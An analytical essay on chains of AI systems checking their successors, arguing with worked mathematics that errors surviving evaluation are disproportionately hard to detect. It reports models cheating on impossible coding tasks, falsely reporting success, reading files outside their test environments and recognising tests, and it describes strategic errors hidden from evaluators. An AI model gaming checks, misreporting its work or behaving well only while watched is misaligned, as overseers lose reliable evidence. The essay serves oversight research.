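# When each AI generation checks the next: why surviving errors may not be random

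## How earlier AI systems check later ones, and the assumption of random error

Bootstrapped alignment is a family of plans for making very capable AI systems safe. People may not be able to check whether systems much more capable than themselves are aligned, meaning that they do what their makers intend. Under these plans, people would build one system that they have good reason to trust and use it to test and correct a slightly more capable successor, which would then do the same for the next system. Anthropic and OpenAI already use older models to test newer ones, so the plans partly extend existing practice.

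When each AI generation checks the next, the risk depends on the errors that nobody catches. The simplest estimate assumes these errors are random. Under that assumption, each check has some small chance of missing an error, and multiplying those chances gives the probability that the error survives every check.

### The chain and its logic

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) summarise the plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* in order to criticise it. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and credit earlier versions of the plan to the researchers Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike. People first satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not scheming, which here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers to align Agent 1 and gather evidence about it. From this evidence,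 they produce a single estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent 1, and it helps assess Agent 2. With each generation, people hand over more of the research.

This argument resembles a mathematical proof by induction, which proves that a statement holds for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first one and that, whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Here the base case is a trustworthy Agent 0, and the inductive step is the claim that a trustworthy Agent N will produce a trustworthy Agent N+1. The hope is that Agent N can do this if the gap in capability between the two is small enough.

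"Trustworthy" has to cover research ability as well as good behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues point out in a footnote that if Agent N+1 is also going to do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether that research will be good enough to support a sound verdict on Agent N+2. If a well-meaning system judged its successor badly, the chain of checks would fail one generation later.

Clymer defends the small steps most directly in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Clymer argues that no system in the chain has to align something vastly smarter than itself. Suppose developers have agents they can trust with machine-learning research that would take a human expert twelve months. They ask these agents to build a system that can be trusted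 with problems that would take an expert twenty-four months. This works only if building that system is itself a twelve-month task.

Clymer suggests two ways for the weaker agents to judge the stronger one. Many of them can work together to score a single output, or they can ask the new system questions to which only they have the answers, such as forecasting questions drawn from historical data. He thinks oversight can generally keep pace with capability because the labour available for oversight grows along with it.

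One commenter under the post objected that every such scheme needs a sharp overseer, which people lack. Clymer told another commenter with a similar worry that a slightly weaker superintelligence, rather than people, will oversee a superintelligence, and that whether to trust that overseer depends on the system before it, and so on down to a system that people can check. This is a fair answer about who does the checking, but it assumes that trust carries over intact from each system to the next, which is again the inductive step.

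Michael Dickens rejects the plan without examining its steps. In his view, companies that adopt it are conceding that they cannot solve the alignment problem themselves, then proposing to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with a method nobody has ever used, when failure would be catastrophic. He wants them to admit this openly and push for global regulation. His argument is about prudence, and it would hold even if the chain had decent odds of success.

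### What older models already do

The fullest public record of one AI generation checking the next is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the tests the company ran before releasing the model in September. The model's predecessor, Mythos 5, did much of the testing. In about 4,100 sessions, either Mythos 5 or a variant of it without safeguards probed the new model in a simulated scenario. This investigator could write the new model's instructions, play the user, invent the results of its tools and rewind a conversation to try another approach. Mythos 5 also scored the sessions on several dozen kinds of behaviour, from deceiving users to helping with fraud. Another older model, Claude Opus 4.8, read samples from every step of one part of the training and flagged episodes in which the new model cheated on its tasks.

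Anthropic then gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the chapter on alignment, with access to much of the staff's internal discussion, and asked whether the draft was a fair account. Mythos 5 judged it accurate but raised reservations about what it left out. For instance, the draft's list of weaknesses in the audit omitted some that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise behaviours that rare. Anthropic had already published a review of the same kind in June.

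People still wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions by hand, and experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts the tests produced. Manual review also found the most instructive failure described in the report.

Part of the training had the model operate ordinary desktop software. A few tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no password, so the training rewarded guessing one or bypassing the login by more drastic means. Anthropic tests its training environments for such loopholes before using them, but it had tested these with older, less capable models, which could not find some of the exploits, and it had not retested the oldest environments after improving its procedure. When staff audited the whole set, they flagged about half of the computer-use environments as either rewarding hacks or making them possible.

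The older models in that case were checking training material, not the successor itself, but the plan also relies on a weaker system searching for what a stronger one will later find. The first attempt went badly. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of these exploits when they get much more computing time and better instructions, which gives some support to Clymer's idea that extra labour can make up for lesser ability.

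Two smaller findings bear on whether each generation can keep checking the next. Anthropic's own tests missed the new model reading files outside its test environment, but an outside partner caught it. A follow-up search showed that the previous generation had done the same. Mythos 5.1 also graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to do so. Even a slight bias like this would matter if Mythos 5.1 is used to judge later models.

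The next model, Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). AI systems again did much of the auditing. This time, according to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through each transcript and a judge scored it. In 43% of the transcripts, the scores indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that shape what it did, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

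People still make the final decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's staff gather a great deal of data, and then the company decides whether the new model has crossed a risk threshold. He calls these decisions "a function of vibes" but adds that most of them turn out well.

OpenAI also used an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to search the written reasoning of its newer models for signs of reasoning about how they would be graded. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as a model called Sol. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended the alignment section to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

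This looks like the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which AI agents generate tests and monitor outputs while people set the targets and weigh the evidence. Even so, much of the evidence about the newest models now consists of older models' judgements.

### Errors, evaluators and miss rates

In this report, an *error* is any way a system departs from what its makers intended, whether or not anyone has noticed it. An *evaluator* is whatever decides whether a candidate system passes, which may be an earlier AI, a test suite, a person or, as at Anthropic, a combination. The *miss rate* is the probability that an evaluator fails to detect a given error that is present, and it varies from error to error. A *blind spot* is a class of errors for which an evaluator's miss rate is close to one.

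A simple spell-checker that only looks words up in a dictionary is an everyday example of an evaluator, with the document as the candidate. It underlines misspellings such as "recieve" almost every time, so its miss rate for them is near zero. But it misses errors that are themselves real words, such as "form" typed for "from". An average miss rate over all typing errors would be accurate for the spell-checker overall, but it wouldn't show how often the checker misses either kind of mistake.

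Anthropic uses "blind spots" a little more loosely, for areas that its audit covers thinly. It lists very long tasks, groups of AI systems working together, and tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules. Most sessions are in English, so misbehaviour that appears more readily in other languages counts too little in the scores. The miss rate may be only somewhat higher in some of these areas, but it can't be determined from the list.

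### The random-error model

The random-error model leaves out these differences. In it, an evaluator misses every error with the same probability at every check, regardless of the outcome of earlier checks.

The arithmetic is then short. Let e be the probability that a new candidate contains a serious error, and m the miss rate. If developers successfully repair whatever the evaluator finds, a flawed system gets through with probability

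f = e × m.

Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in ten has a serious error and the evaluator misses one in ten of these errors. Then f, the chance that a candidate has a serious error and the evaluator misses it, is 1%. The probability of n generations in a row without a missed serious error is (1 − f)^n. For fifty generations, that is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

A check that works 99 times in 100 therefore has a 39% chance of failing at least once over fifty generations. Adding the risks together is nearly accurate when they are small and the chain is short, but fifty risks of 1% sum to 50%, which is too high because it counts a chain with two failures twice. To have 99% confidence in all fifty generations, developers would need to reduce the failure rate per generation to about 0.02%, or one in five thousand. At the ten-week interval between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, fifty generations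 would take between nine and ten years. Under the plan, AI systems would do more and more of the work, which could shorten the interval considerably.

Some of the assumptions behind the 61% could make it too high, and others too low. One assumption is that failures in different generations are independent. Without it, but with the risk still at 1% per generation, the figure can be anywhere from 50%, if no two failures ever occur in the same chain, to 99%, if they always occur together. So correlation between generations doesn't necessarily lower the figure, provided the 1% is right.

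Another assumption is that a single failure ruins the chain. Clymer instead expects a "basin of instruction following", in which a partly aligned system can still build a better aligned one. If later generations find and repair the flaws they inherit, 61% is too pessimistic. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about later correction. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes and the harm done in the meantime is tolerable, but a mistaken safety assessment may put a misaligned system into use before anyone discovers the mistake.

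The result is most sensitive to misjudging how often the evaluator misses errors. If it misses three in ten of the errors that occur, instead of one in ten, the failure rate per generation rises from 1% to 3%, and the chance that all fifty generations succeed drops from 61% to about 22%.

If errors were random, developers could easily measure the miss rate. They could plant a hundred known errors in a test system and count how many the evaluator finds. If it finds ninety, the miss rate is about 10%, and under the random-error model they could apply that figure to unknown errors too. But people can plant only the errors they have thought of, while an unknown error in a finished system has already got past every check. If the errors that pass a check are not a random sample of the original errors, the miss rate measured on planted errors may not apply to them.

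## The argument, and four kinds of surviving error

A check that finds nine errors in ten does not leave a random tenth behind, because it finds some kinds of error more easily than others. Applied to a chain of AI generations, the objection to the random-error model runs as follows:

1. Errors differ in how easily a given evaluator detects them.
2. Developers remove the errors that the evaluator detects, so the ones that remain are disproportionately hard for it to detect.
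3. Later evaluators miss much the same errors.
4. The surviving errors pass to the next generation, or arise there again.
5. Some of them are dangerous.
6. So an estimate that treats errors as random will put the number of dangerous errors left after many checks too low.

### What is certain and what needs evidence

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1, which holds even for the spell-checker. Premise 2 then follows by arithmetic. Take a hundred errors, and suppose the evaluator has a 5% chance of missing each of ninety of them and a 55% chance of missing each of the other ten. On average it misses 4.5 of the easy errors and 5.5 of the hard ones, so its overall miss rate is 10%. But the hard errors, which were a tenth of the total before the check, are now more than half of what is left. In general,

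share among survivors = original share × (miss rate for that class ÷ average miss rate).

Any class of error with an above-average miss rate therefore makes up a larger share of the errors after the check than before it. The shares stay the same only if every class has the same miss rate, as in the random-error model.

The random-error estimate can still be exactly right for a single check. If developers know the true average miss rate, they will correctly expect ten of the hundred errors to survive, even if some were harder to find than others. Their estimate will be wrong if they measured that rate on planted errors that were easier to find than natural ones, or if they assume the same 10% miss rate for a second check. The same evaluator, run again, would miss about a third of the remaining errors.

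Premise 2 also assumes that developers can fix what they find. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that people can probably fix a problem as long as they can see it and keep trying, so the worrying cases are those where this cycle of trying and fixing breaks down. Filtering is an awkward case because the cycle seems to be working. Every round fixes real problems, and the list of known ones gets shorter.

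The remaining premises are empirical. If a second evaluator were strong where the first is weak, few errors would get past both, and the random-error estimate could be too high. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect the evaluators' weaknesses to overlap instead. AI agents share training data and architectures, and agents trained against the same reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) inherit its biases. These reasons don't establish how much overlap to expect.

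Errors can carry over when developers build the successor from the old system, or recur when they train a new one on similar data by similar methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that errors can also spread through research. If an agent proposes a flawed measure of alignment, the flaw spreads to all later work that optimises against that measure. In one real case, Mythos 5.1 read files outside its test environment, as its predecessor had done, and the error went unnoticed until an outside partner caught it. This suggests that a different evaluator can help.

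Premise 5 is that some surviving errors are dangerous. An error can be hard to detect because it has little effect, and developers presumably search hardest for the most harmful errors, so the average survivor should be less dangerous than the average error. But the rare, serious behaviours that Anthropic's audit could not characterise are evidence for the premise. The argument needs only a few dangerous errors to survive, though their number matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to deploy.

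Even if all five premises hold, developers may not make the estimate that the conclusion criticises. One reader of the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted on LessWrong expects people to discount all AI-made research, because they will know it contains mistakes but not where. Millions of AI-written papers might then shift opinion only as much as thousands of human ones would. The reader therefore sees lost productivity as the main problem and overconfidence as a lesser one. It seems right that people would discount the research, but to decide by how much, they would need to know how many errors slip through, and they have no good way to measure that.

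### Training for approval

The clearest statement of the argument is from Bowkis and colleagues, in May 2026. Their version concerns AI agents that do alignment research, and it goes further than the five premises above by adding training to checking. Much of this research has no clear criteria for success, and humans misjudge it in systematic ways. An example is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is scheming.

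Developers train such agents partly on people's approval of their work. Where approval matches correctness, this training makes the work more correct. Elsewhere it rewards work for looking correct, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen without any agent scheming, and more training may make the mistakes even harder to notice. Human researchers want their peers' approval too, so Bowkis and colleagues claim only a difference of degree between agents and humans.

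Bowkis and colleagues support this with reasoning more than measurement, though they do cite figures on misbehaviour. When set impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that trained models still misbehave often when a task is hard, but Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are currently easy to catch. The figures also cover only misbehaviour that evaluators caught, so they can't show where the uncaught errors lie.

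Yudkowsky had earlier put much the same problem to Clymer, in a discussion of another of Clymer's posts. He imagined that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, wanted an AI that would say honestly whether social conformity was behind the foundation's own forecast of human-level AI by about 2050. In his example, the foundation can train the AI only on its own material, and its judges give every essay prize to someone who reassures them. Yudkowsky asked how those judges' verdicts could produce an AI with better views than theirs. He argued that machine learning can turn an ability to recognise solutions into a system that produces them, but if the judges can't recognise a solution, training will favour whatever exploits the flaws in their judgement.

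Clymer agreed that training an AI to tell people what they want to hear would fail. He proposed simulating a trusted expert who works for three months, then having copies of that simulation build one of the same expert working for six, and so on, so that each step is small. He acknowledged that small errors might compound if nobody looked for them, but argued that faithful simulations would look for them.

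This doesn't quite answer the objection, since looking helps only with errors that the simulations can notice. Clymer suggested a better answer, which was to use a varied population of simulations that would tend to fail in different ways and could spot one another's faults. This directly denies premise 3, and whether it succeeds depends on how different the simulations really are.

### What produced the error

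The term "adversarially selected" fits some of the errors left after a check much better than others, depending on how they survived.

A *random error* survives by luck, so it is neither adversarial nor selected. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand, whatever the topic, and testers sample two thousand conversations. They have about a 14% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A fresh sample of two thousand would probably expose the problem, so repeating the check works well.

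A *filtered error* survives because the evaluator is bad at detecting that kind of error. It is selected, but not adversarially, because nothing shaped it to escape detection. Loopholes in Anthropic's login-screen tasks that older models could not find are a close parallel in training material. Repeating the same check helps little, but a different check may help a lot.

Testers can also look for blind spots of this sort systematically, as an engineer who works on testing physical AI systems pointed out in a comment on the LessWrong summary. They can list the situations that matter, measure how many the tests have covered, and keep searching for missing ones. Once they find a hidden failure, it usually becomes an ordinary test. The engineer conceded that the list is never complete, and that the method helps least where a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

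A *trained-in error* is one whose form results from the check. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever an automatic checker catches it making a false claim, but the checker misses falsehoods hedged with "some experts believe". The model could learn to make fewer false claims or to hedge them, and training would reward either change. Without the checker, the model would still have made false claims, but probably in plainer language. The word "adversarially" fits in a technical sense, because training searches for behaviour that scores well, and some of that behaviour defeats the checker. Nobody intends this result, and the model doesn't need to know that the checker exists.

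In a *strategic error*, the system recognises that people are evaluating it and deliberately behaves well until they stop. Such errors do involve an opponent, so "adversarially selected" is literally true of them. Recognising a test doesn't by itself make an error strategic, so the signs of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2's audit aren't enough to show strategic errors. Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside so that their conclusion would not depend on it.

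An error can change category over time. A habit that one generation's tests miss by chance may later earn high scores, and training will then strengthen it.

### Selection without an adversary

Selection can produce a disguise that nobody intended, as it did in rice fields. The common form of barnyard grass, one of the world's worst agricultural weeds, sprawls and has red stems. About a thousand years ago, a form that grows upright and has green stems, like rice, spread from the Yangtze region. *Hiding in plain sight*, Washington University in St. Louis' account of a genomic study, attributes the resemblance to weeding by hand. Farmers pulled up the plants that stood out, so over hundreds of generations the surviving weeds came to look more like rice.

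The imitation has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice region of the United States, although common barnyard grass is a major weed in the country. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist who worked on the study, speculates that this is because American farms rely on machines, so a weed gains little by looking like rice. The comparison is suggestive, but the two regions differ in many other ways, including how long people have grown rice there. Selection also continues when farmers change how they control weeds. The review *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* treats herbicide resistance as a more pressing example of the same process.

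The weeds also show how filtered errors can come to resemble trained-in ones. At first, weeding was only a filter, and farmers overlooked plants that happened to look a little more like rice. But the survivors' offspring inherited the resemblance, with variations, and were weeded again. After hundreds of rounds, weeding had shaped the plant almost as training would have. The same could happen in a chain of AI systems if developers built each generation from the survivors of the last, even if they never trained any system against the check. If each generation started from scratch, its errors would go through the same filter but would not have adapted to it over earlier generations.

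A faster, measurable version of this problem occurred in Sweden. In 2006, doctors there discovered a variant of chlamydia that lacked 377 letters of DNA. Two widely used tests, made by Abbott and Roche, targeted only the missing stretch, so they failed to detect the variant. A third test, from Becton Dickinson, targeted a different sequence and still worked. People with false negative results went untreated and kept spreading the infection.

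*Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) compared counties that had used different tests. The variant made up 20% to 64% of chlamydia cases in counties that had used Abbott or Roche tests, and 7% to 19% in counties that had used Becton Dickinson tests. Between early 2004 and early 2006, the share of positive tests fell from 7.8% to 6.7% in the Abbott and Roche counties and barely changed in the others. Until someone found the variant, people could easily have mistaken the tests' failure for a decline in the disease.

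The tests that failed came from two companies, but both had chosen the same target, so having more than one supplier gave no protection. Herrmann and colleagues caution against attributing the whole difference to the tests. The county with the highest share may have had the variant for longer, and they could not rule out that the variant had some other advantage over ordinary strains.

Malaria gives evidence on whether such a test creates the variants it misses. Most rapid malaria tests in Africa detect a protein called HRP2, and some parasites have lost the gene for it. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* estimates that these tests would miss 9.7% of cases of the main malaria parasite in the border areas surveyed. It attributes the spread of the deletion to treating only people who test positive. But *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3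 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* shows that parasites with the deletion were circulating before the tests came into wide use. So the tests seem to have acted as a filter, favouring a deletion that already existed. According to modelling cited in *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum*, relying on HRP2 alone strongly selects for parasites that have lost the gene, whereas using a test that also detects a second protein does not.

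### How this relates to Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In its basic model, which resembles a safety check, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a measure M, so it admits every candidate whose M reaches a threshold.

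The variant they call *regressional* needs only an imperfect measure. If M equals G plus noise, the highest-scoring candidates tend to have favourable noise as well as real merit, so their true quality is lower on average than their scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

Random and filtered errors both belong here. In the basketball example, random errors are like careless readings of a player's height, which tend to average out if the coach measures again. Filtered errors are like the gap between height and skill, which remains no matter how many times the coach measures. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule, which here means marking each score down by the amount of noise one expects. That works if one knows how large the gap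 usually is, but nobody knows this for errors that no evaluator has detected.

In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes candidates into a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal as well. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. An evaluator that developers validated on weaker systems could fail in the same way when it judges a stronger one. The errors it missed would be filtered errors, even though no one had trained against the check. Manheim and Garrabrant also note that selection can work across generations, with each new set of candidates descending from the last set selected.

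Trained-in errors are harder to classify. They often fit the *causal* variant, in which somebody acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, and so breaks its link to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers run long, but a reward model that learns this pattern will then favour longer answers that are no better. Training also gives the system a reason of sorts to score well, however, and Manheim and Garrabrant discuss incentives separately as "cobra effects", after the story that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The better label depends on whether one sees the system as something developers adjust or as an agent responding to a reward.

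The *adversarial* variant covers strategic errors, in which an agent with its own goals knows how the regulator will select and acts accordingly. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded this variant because the models in its experiments were not capable enough to manipulate the measure on purpose. It warned that its results might no longer hold once models had that ability.

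Goodhart's law also bears on whether any of the survivors are dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing hard for a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. More pressure is merely useless when such gaps are rare enough, but it can do harm when they are more common, because the highest scores increasingly come from candidates with a huge gap. In a safety check, such a candidate would be a badly misaligned system that passes with an excellent score. An average miss rate doesn't measure how common these systems are.

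### Random and worst-case errors in coding theory

Engineers who send data over noisy lines have long had to decide whether to plan for random errors or worst-case ones, and the mathematical results for the two cases are very different.

The simplest protection is to send every bit three times and take the majority value, so a message of 1,000 bits becomes 3,000. If noise flips 30 of these at random, then about three times in four no two flips hit copies of the same bit, and the whole message is recovered correctly. Somebody choosing the 30 flips on purpose would flip two copies of each of 15 bits, which corrupts those 15 bits of the message.

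Better codes do far more with less repetition, but the difference remains. The *rate* of a code is the number of message bits per bit sent, so tripling has a rate of one third. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, set out both cases. If noise flips each bit independently with probability p, reliable communication is possible at any rate below

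1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This limit is above zero for every p below 1/2. If the receiver must instead recover from every pattern of flips affecting up to a fraction p of the bits, the achievable rate falls to zero at p = 1/4.

At p = 0.1, the limit for random flips is about 0.53. Formulas from Alrabiah and Guruswami put the best guaranteed rate between 0.28 and 0.47. At p = 0.25, the limit for random flips is still about 0.19, but the best guaranteed rate is zero.

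The threshold exists because, to guarantee recovery, any two valid transmissions must differ in more than twice as many places as there can be flips. Otherwise, some pattern of flips would leave the receiver unable to tell which one was sent. If clearly more than a quarter of the bits can flip, the transmissions must all differ from one another in clearly more than half their places, and only a handful of long bit strings can do that. *Generalized List Decoding* (2019) states that if the fraction of flips is 1/4 + ε, a code can contain at most 1 + 1/(4ε) different messages. At 30%, the maximum is six messages, however long the transmission.

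None of these numbers carries over to AI systems, where nobody can cap the fraction of errors in advance. But how much protection is enough still depends on how the errors arise as well as on their rate, and there are cases between pure chance and a deliberate opponent. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, point out that some codes that work very well against independent errors fail badly when errors come in long runs. Ordinary interference can produce such runs without an adversary.

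Guruswami and Smith also study an opponent who knows the code and the message and can flip any bits up to the permitted fraction, but must choose them without seeing the random choices the sender makes while encoding. Against this opponent, the sender can get as close as they like to the rate for random noise. The sender loses that advantage if the opponent can see the transmitted bits. Even an opponent who looks at each bit separately, with no memory of earlier ones, makes reliable communication impossible at any positive rate once the permitted fraction exceeds 1/4, if the receiver must give a single answer.

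## Why repeated checks remove fewer errors than multiplication suggests

A second run of the same evaluator finds a smaller share of the errors present than the first did, because the remaining errors are harder to find. Multiplying the average miss rate by itself therefore underestimates the share of errors that survive both runs. If developers know how much the miss rate varies from one error to another, they can calculate the size of the underestimate using mathematics that software engineers worked out decades ago.

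### Independent teams, related failures

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software reliable through redundancy, as they did with hardware. Several teams would separately write versions of the same program, and a computer would run them all and use the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, the combined system would be much more reliable than any single version.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separately written programs don't necessarily fail independently. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of possible programmers whose version would fail on x. Two versions from separate teams both fail on x with probability θ(x)². But the input isn't known in advance, so if one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other version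 is more likely to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input.

They illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so multiplication gives a 25% probability of two tails. The true probability is half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6², which is 26%. It is higher because both coins depend on the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

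A gap of one percentage point hardly matters, but multiplication can be far off when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee also assumed a case in which every programmer handles the same 99% or so of inputs correctly, and no more than a tenth of programmers fail on any other input. The average version then fails on two inputs in ten thousand. Multiplication suggests that five versions are enough to get the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but it would actually take seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had no data from which to estimate the real distribution, but a well-known experiment soon supplied some. Its 27 versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*).

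### The formula for repeated checks

The same reasoning applies to finding errors in a single system. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, put faults in the place of inputs and fault-finding procedures in the place of programs. Let m(i) be the probability that an evaluator misses error i, and let E stand for the average over all errors. One run misses a randomly chosen error with probability E[m]. If the two runs are independent for any particular error, both miss error i with probability m(i)². Averaging over all the errors gives

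E[m²] = E[m]² + Var(m).

The first term on the right is the answer from multiplication. The second is the variance, the average squared distance of the miss rates from their mean. The variance is zero if every error has the same miss rate and positive otherwise, so multiplication underestimates how many errors survive repeated runs of one procedure unless the procedure finds all errors equally well. Littlewood and colleagues think it certain that no real procedure does.

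Suppose a system has 100 errors. The evaluator has a 10% chance of missing each of 90 easy ones and a 90% chance of missing each of 10 hard ones. The average miss rate is 0.18 and the variance is 0.0576, so E[m²] is 0.0324 + 0.0576 = 0.09. Two checks therefore leave nine errors on average, where multiplication predicts about three. The gap widens with each further check:

| Checks | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | Total left | Random-error prediction |
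|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | almost none | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.000004 |

The first run finds 82% of the errors present, the second finds 50% of what is left, the third 18% and the fourth 11%. Developers would need 22 runs to bring the expected number of remaining errors below one, whereas three would be enough under the random-error model.

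Developers see only the errors the evaluator finds, and those counts fall reassuringly, from about 82 in the first run to 9 in the second and 2 in the third. A developer who believed the random-error model could use the first two counts to estimate the original number of errors. The second run found about a ninth as many as the first, so under that model each run misses about one error in nine. The developer would estimate that there were 92 errors at the start and that one was left after two runs, when nine were actually left.

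A better test is to plant known errors and run the evaluator on the same set several times without removing any. The share it misses in both of two runs estimates E[m²], and subtracting the square of the average miss rate gives an estimate of the variance. Planted errors may still be easier to find than natural ones, but the test would show whether repeated checks remove as many of the planted errors as multiplication suggests.

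Sorting errors into classes, as the example does, captures only part of the variance in miss rates. If some of the hard errors have a miss rate of 0.85 and others 0.95, treating them all as 0.9 slightly underestimates the share that survive repeated checks. The effect can be larger in practice. In data on railway-signalling software that Littlewood and colleagues analyse, the estimated share of faults surviving a double check was 20.7% using two broad classes and 24.4% treating each fault separately.

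If an evaluator gives the same verdict every time, every m(i) is either 0 or 1, and a second run finds nothing new, as with the spell-checker. An AI evaluator's verdicts usually vary from run to run, so repeating it should help with any error that it sometimes notices.

At the other extreme from a sharp split between easy and hard, the miss rates could be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average of mⁿ is then

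∫₀¹ mⁿ dm = 1/(n + 1),

so ten checks leave 1/11 of the errors. The average miss rate is one half, and the random-error model would predict 1/1024. There is no distinct blind spot here, and every check removes something. But after ten checks, an eleventh would miss 11 out of every 12 errors still present.

### Taking a vote

Developers might instead run several copies of an evaluator and go with the majority, which reduces false alarms. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, adding program versions to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely on any input that more than half of programmers get wrong.

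A single run misses nine of the ten hard errors on average, and a majority vote among three runs misses 9.7. The vote does much better on the easy errors, leaving 2.5 instead of 9, so the total falls from 18 to about 12. As the number of voters grows, the easy errors would nearly disappear, but all ten hard ones would remain. If a single objection counts as a detection, three runs leave 7.4 errors in total, but developers then have to deal with every false alarm from any run.

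Errors differ in how much harm they do, so a plain count is an imperfect measure. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same formulas hold if they weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail. Developers could in principle weight errors by the harm they would do. In the example, three checks would remove 99.9% of the danger if it all came from the easy errors, but only 27% if it all came from the hard ones. The evaluator's average miss rate, counting every error equally, would be 18% in both cases.

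### Adding a different evaluator

With two different evaluators, A and B, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen error is

E[m_A m_B] = E[m_A] E[m_B] + Cov(m_A, m_B).

For two different checks, A and B, the covariance between their chances of missing an error replaces the variance. It is positive if A and B tend to miss the same errors, and negative if each tends to catch the errors the other misses. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different checks may remove more errors than multiplication predicts.

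Suppose 90 of the same 100 errors are also easy for B to catch and 10 are hard, with the same miss rates as A. If B's hard errors are the same ten as A's, using both leaves nine errors, the same as running A twice. If five of the ten are the same, 5.8 errors remain. If only one is the same, as expected by chance, 3.2 remain, which is what multiplication predicts. If none are the same, 2.6 remain.

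So the possible gain over independence is small here and the possible loss is large. Even so, B never does worse than a second run of A. Littlewood and colleagues prove this generally. If running A twice would leave as many errors as running B twice, then running each once leaves fewer, unless the two have identical miss rates for every error. With several such procedures, spreading the runs as evenly as possible among them works best. This holds even when the covariance is positive, so developers have a reason to use more than one evaluator even if they can't show that their evaluators fail independently.

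The condition about equal quality matters. Suppose B is a mediocre evaluator that misses half the errors of every kind. Running A and then B leaves nine errors, the same as running A twice, so if B were slightly worse, repeating A would be the better choice. As a third check after two runs of A, however, B would cut the remaining nine errors to 4.5, whereas a third run of A would leave 7.4. The more often developers have already run a strong check, the more useful a weak but different check becomes compared with running the strong one again.

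People have to measure how much the blind spots of real evaluators overlap, and the overlap can vary from task to task. Littlewood and colleagues applied the same two methods to two railway programs and found a slightly positive covariance for one and a negative covariance for the other.

All these formulas assume that, for any particular error, one evaluator's success or failure is independent of the other's. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, show how shared testing can break that assumption. They consider two programs written by separate teams and then debugged with the same tests. The tests remove the same weaknesses from both programs and leave the same ones behind, which adds another variance term to the probability that both fail.

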